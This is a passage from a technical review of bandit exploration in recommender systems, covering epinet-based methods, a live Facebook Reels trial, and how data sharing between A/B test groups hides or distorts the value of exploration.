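Zhu and Van Roy used the same news data without simulating clicks. Each log entry lists the articles a user saw together and which ones the user clicked. An algorithm picks one article from the list, and the researchers look up the user's recorded response. Their system, Epistemic Neural Recommendation (ENR), combines an epinet with a network that models how user and article features interact.

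The table gives averages over ten runs of 375,000 rounds. All the methods except ENR use neural collaborative filtering, an established network design. NeuralLinUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling compute their uncertainty from the network's last layer.

| Method | Click-through rate | Time per choice (ms) | Training time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 18.2% | 0.79 | 130 |
| NeuralLinUCB | 20.3% | 6.2 | 150 |
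| Neural Thompson Sampling | 20.7% | 13 | 160 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 20.9% | 0.81 | 930 |
| Epinet | 21.9% | 1.2 | 160 |
| ENR | 22.8% | 0.95 | 180 |

A greedy policy scored 18.1%, so epsilon-greedy's random picks added almost nothing. The ensemble chose as quickly as epsilon-greedy but took seven times as long to train, while the epinet was fast at both. ENR also needed fewer interactions to reach a click-through rate of 20%, taking 62,000 compared with 142,000 for the best ensemble.

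A second test used short videos from a dataset that records how almost all of 1,411 users responded to each of 3,327 videos. The algorithms could choose from the whole catalogue, which made computing time more important. Neural Thompson Sampling took 1.7 seconds per choice, compared with 0.012 seconds for ENR.

While the algorithms were learning, ENR outperformed the best ensemble by 9% on the news data and 3% on the videos. In a separate evaluation, it outperformed the best method without an epinet by about 6% on both datasets. The abstract gives the larger figure for each dataset, as "at least 9% and 6%".

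Zhu and Van Roy did not test ENR's network design with a greedy policy, so part of ENR's lead may come from the design itself. The comparison between the epinet and the ensemble is cleaner because both used the same base network. In that comparison, the epinet's click-through rate was 5% higher. They did not test dropout.

The news logs also leave out the hardest part of item cold start, which is finding good articles that the existing recommender missed. Every list contains only articles that Microsoft's recommender had already selected, so the test could not measure whether an algorithm can find others.

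### The epinet trial on Facebook Reels

Jeon and colleagues tested an epinet live on Facebook short videos with fewer than 10,000 impressions. An impression meant that a video stayed on the screen for at least a quarter of a second. The epinet ran in one of several sources that supply candidate videos to a separate ranking model, which determines the final selection. Facebook also reserves some space for cold-start videos.

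The trial lasted five days, with about 12 million users in each group. In the control group, the same source proposed videos greedily. With the epinet, impressions rose by 17% overall. They rose sharply for the videos with the fewest impressions and fell modestly for those with more. Likes per impression also improved most for the videos with the fewest impressions, and users watched a larger share of the proposed videos to the end.

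Exploration usually reduces engagement at first, so an immediate rise in likes is surprising. One possible reason is that, besides the epinet, the treatment included an extra prediction network that the control lacked. This network may have improved recommendations without any exploration. Running the new system with the epinet's random input fixed at zero would have separated the two effects.

The epinet and the extra network learned to predict only the watch score, which records whether a user watched enough of a video for its length. The new system chose videos by their predicted watch score, so it is also puzzling that the watch score per impression improved less clearly than likes or completed views.

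Both groups' models also trained every hour on pooled data from the service's other sources, so the epinet group supplied only a tiny share of the training data. Jeon and colleagues argue that little information passed between the groups because the model represented their users differently enough. But both groups drew on the same videos, and what the model learned about a video from one group could affect its predictions for the other.

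The researchers left dropout out of the trial because earlier work had criticised its uncertainty estimates, and ensembles because of the computation they require. The trial is therefore evidence that the new system as a whole works better than a greedy one, but it cannot show whether an epinet explores better than dropout.

### How shared data hide the value of exploration

Many live tests share data between groups, as the Reels trial did. In an ordinary A/B test, a service assigns users at random to two algorithms but trains both on everyone's responses. The exploring group's results then suffer when it tries poor items, while the greedy group benefits from the resulting data without having to explore.

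Suppose an established article has a click-through rate of 4%. Editors add ten new articles, nine with a rate of 2% and one with a rate of 6%. An exploring algorithm and a greedy one each serve 100,000 visitors. The exploring algorithm shows each new article to 1,000 of its first 10,000 visitors, while the greedy one shows the established article to all of its first 10,000. Each algorithm then updates and shows whichever article has done best in its data.

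| Data used for training | Clicks, exploring algorithm | Clicks, greedy algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups' data | 5,640 | 5,800 |
| Own group's data only | 5,640 | 4,000 |

When the two algorithms share data, the greedy one appears 3% better because it skips the trial period but still learns from the exploring algorithm's data which article is best. If it learned only from its own data, it would never find that article, and the exploring algorithm would earn 41% more clicks, so a service that relied on the shared-data test would choose the wrong algorithm.

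Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, proved that this reversal is a general problem. In a bandit without features, a greedy policy running alone has regret that grows in proportion to T. When it shares data with a UCB or epsilon-greedy algorithm, its regret stays below a constant. The greedy policy then appears better in the test by an amount that grows only with log T, when it is actually worse by an amount that grows with T. The test still identifies the better algorithm if the other one is worse because it explores too much.

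A field experiment on a large recommender also showed data leaking between groups in practice. The treatment increased recommendations of recently published content, and users in the control group began to consume more of it too, although their algorithm had not changed. The experiment assigned whole countries to each group, so the change in the control group is unlikely to have come mainly from users following friends in the treatment group.

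Li, Wang and Wang suggest checking for a reversal by gradually moving more users to the apparent winner. If overall results get worse, the apparent winner is probably the wrong choice. In the example, the average is 5,720 clicks per 100,000 visitors when the two algorithms share traffic equally, and 4,000 when everyone gets the greedy one. In a live service the fall may take time to appear, because the greedy algorithm keeps the data already collected and its results worsen only as new items arrive.

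### Training each group on its own data

The direct solution is to train each algorithm only on its own group's data, as the Twitter test did. Guo, Naeff and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System*, tried both designs in turn on Meta's short videos. They grouped videos into a few hundred topics and added a UCB bonus to the ranking model's score:

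bonus = gamma √(ln N / n)

Here N is the number of recommendations the user has received, n is the number from that topic, and gamma sets the amount of exploration. For a user who has seen 100 football videos and three romantic ones, the bonus is 0.22 gamma for football and 1.24 gamma for romance. The bonus depends only on these counts, so it doesn't require an uncertainty estimate from the network.

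For the first three weeks, both groups used a ranking model trained on everyone's data. Plays rose in the exploring group compared with the control group, but the gain then began to fade. For the next two weeks, each group had its own model, and the gain grew again. The overall gain was around 0.5%.

Leakage would produce this pattern, because the control model gradually catches up while the data are shared, then loses access to new discoveries. Users' behaviour is also consistent with learning. In the first phase, after an initial boost possibly due to novelty, users in the exploring group skipped more videos than the control group. After the split, their skip rate returned to about the control group's level, and they replayed videos more often.

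Guo and colleagues treat the two phases as lower and upper bounds on the benefit of exploration. The second is not a true upper bound because the control group's history already included recommendations from the shared model, and two weeks may be too short for the full benefit to develop.

With separate training, the service also has to train and store two models for every experiment, and each model learns from less data. The loss is greatest for new items. If a new video gets 1,000 showings a day and 1% of users are in the test group, that group's model learns from about ten of those showings.

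*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) compares separate training with two alternatives: dividing the items as well as the users, and assigning whole clusters of users to the same algorithm. If users in a cluster have similar tastes, most of the data that affect a user's recommendations come from people assigned to the same algorithm, even when the models share a log.

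A service could also switch all users between the two algorithms over time. But the greedy algorithm could then use what the other algorithm discovered in the previous period, and seasonal changes in demand could be mistaken for differences between the algorithms.

### Splitting the catalogue

An experiment cannot measure how many new items eventually succeed if the test and control groups choose from the same catalogue, even if each group has its own model. Once exploration makes a video popular, the control group can see it too, and the video counts as a success for the whole service. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023), which tests new-content recommendations, therefore gives each group its own part of the catalogue. For example, 5% of users see only a random 5% of the items, and another 5% of users see only a different 5%.

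Each item's record then comes from a single algorithm, so the service can compare how many items in each part reach a given number of daily impressions. Each part has the same share of users as of items, so each item gets about as much traffic as it would if the whole service used that part's algorithm.

*Online Matching* (2023) used a split of this kind on YouTube to test a diagonal version of LinUCB on fresh videos. The researchers divided the videos into ten slices and exposed one slice to 6% of user traffic in each experiment. More videos reached an audience, and overall engagement fell by only 0.05%. Because 10% of the fresh videos shared 6% of the traffic, each video got about 60% of the traffic it would have received if the two percentages had been equal. The test may therefore have understated how many videos would succeed after a full launch.

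Splitting the catalogue leaves users in both groups with far fewer items to choose from. An algorithm that does well on a tenth of the videos may not have the same advantage on all of them, particularly if its strength is finding rare matches in a large catalogue.

The 2023 short-video experiment by Su and colleagues used the same kind of split. Google researchers have since extended neural-linear exploration to ranking models that predict several outcomes at once. *Multi-Task Neural Linear Bandit for Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports a live test of such a method on a platform with billions of users.

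A model that predicts several outcomes from the same hidden features can use one matrix A to track uncertainty for all of them, because A contains no rewards. The memory needed for A therefore doesn't grow with the number of outcomes. It is harder to combine the uncertainty about each outcome into a single score for ranking.

The 2026 live tests by Zhao and Zhao and by Lee and Kang changed the priors of simple click models, so they provide no evidence about approximate posteriors for neural networks. However, Lee and Kang address a statistical problem that affects any test of item cold start. Responses to the same comment all depend on how appealing it is, so a thousand showings of one comment provide little evidence about new comments in general. Lee and Kang therefore resampled whole comments to calculate margins of error for the cold-start results, but resampled users for the overall results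 and the breakdowns by segment.
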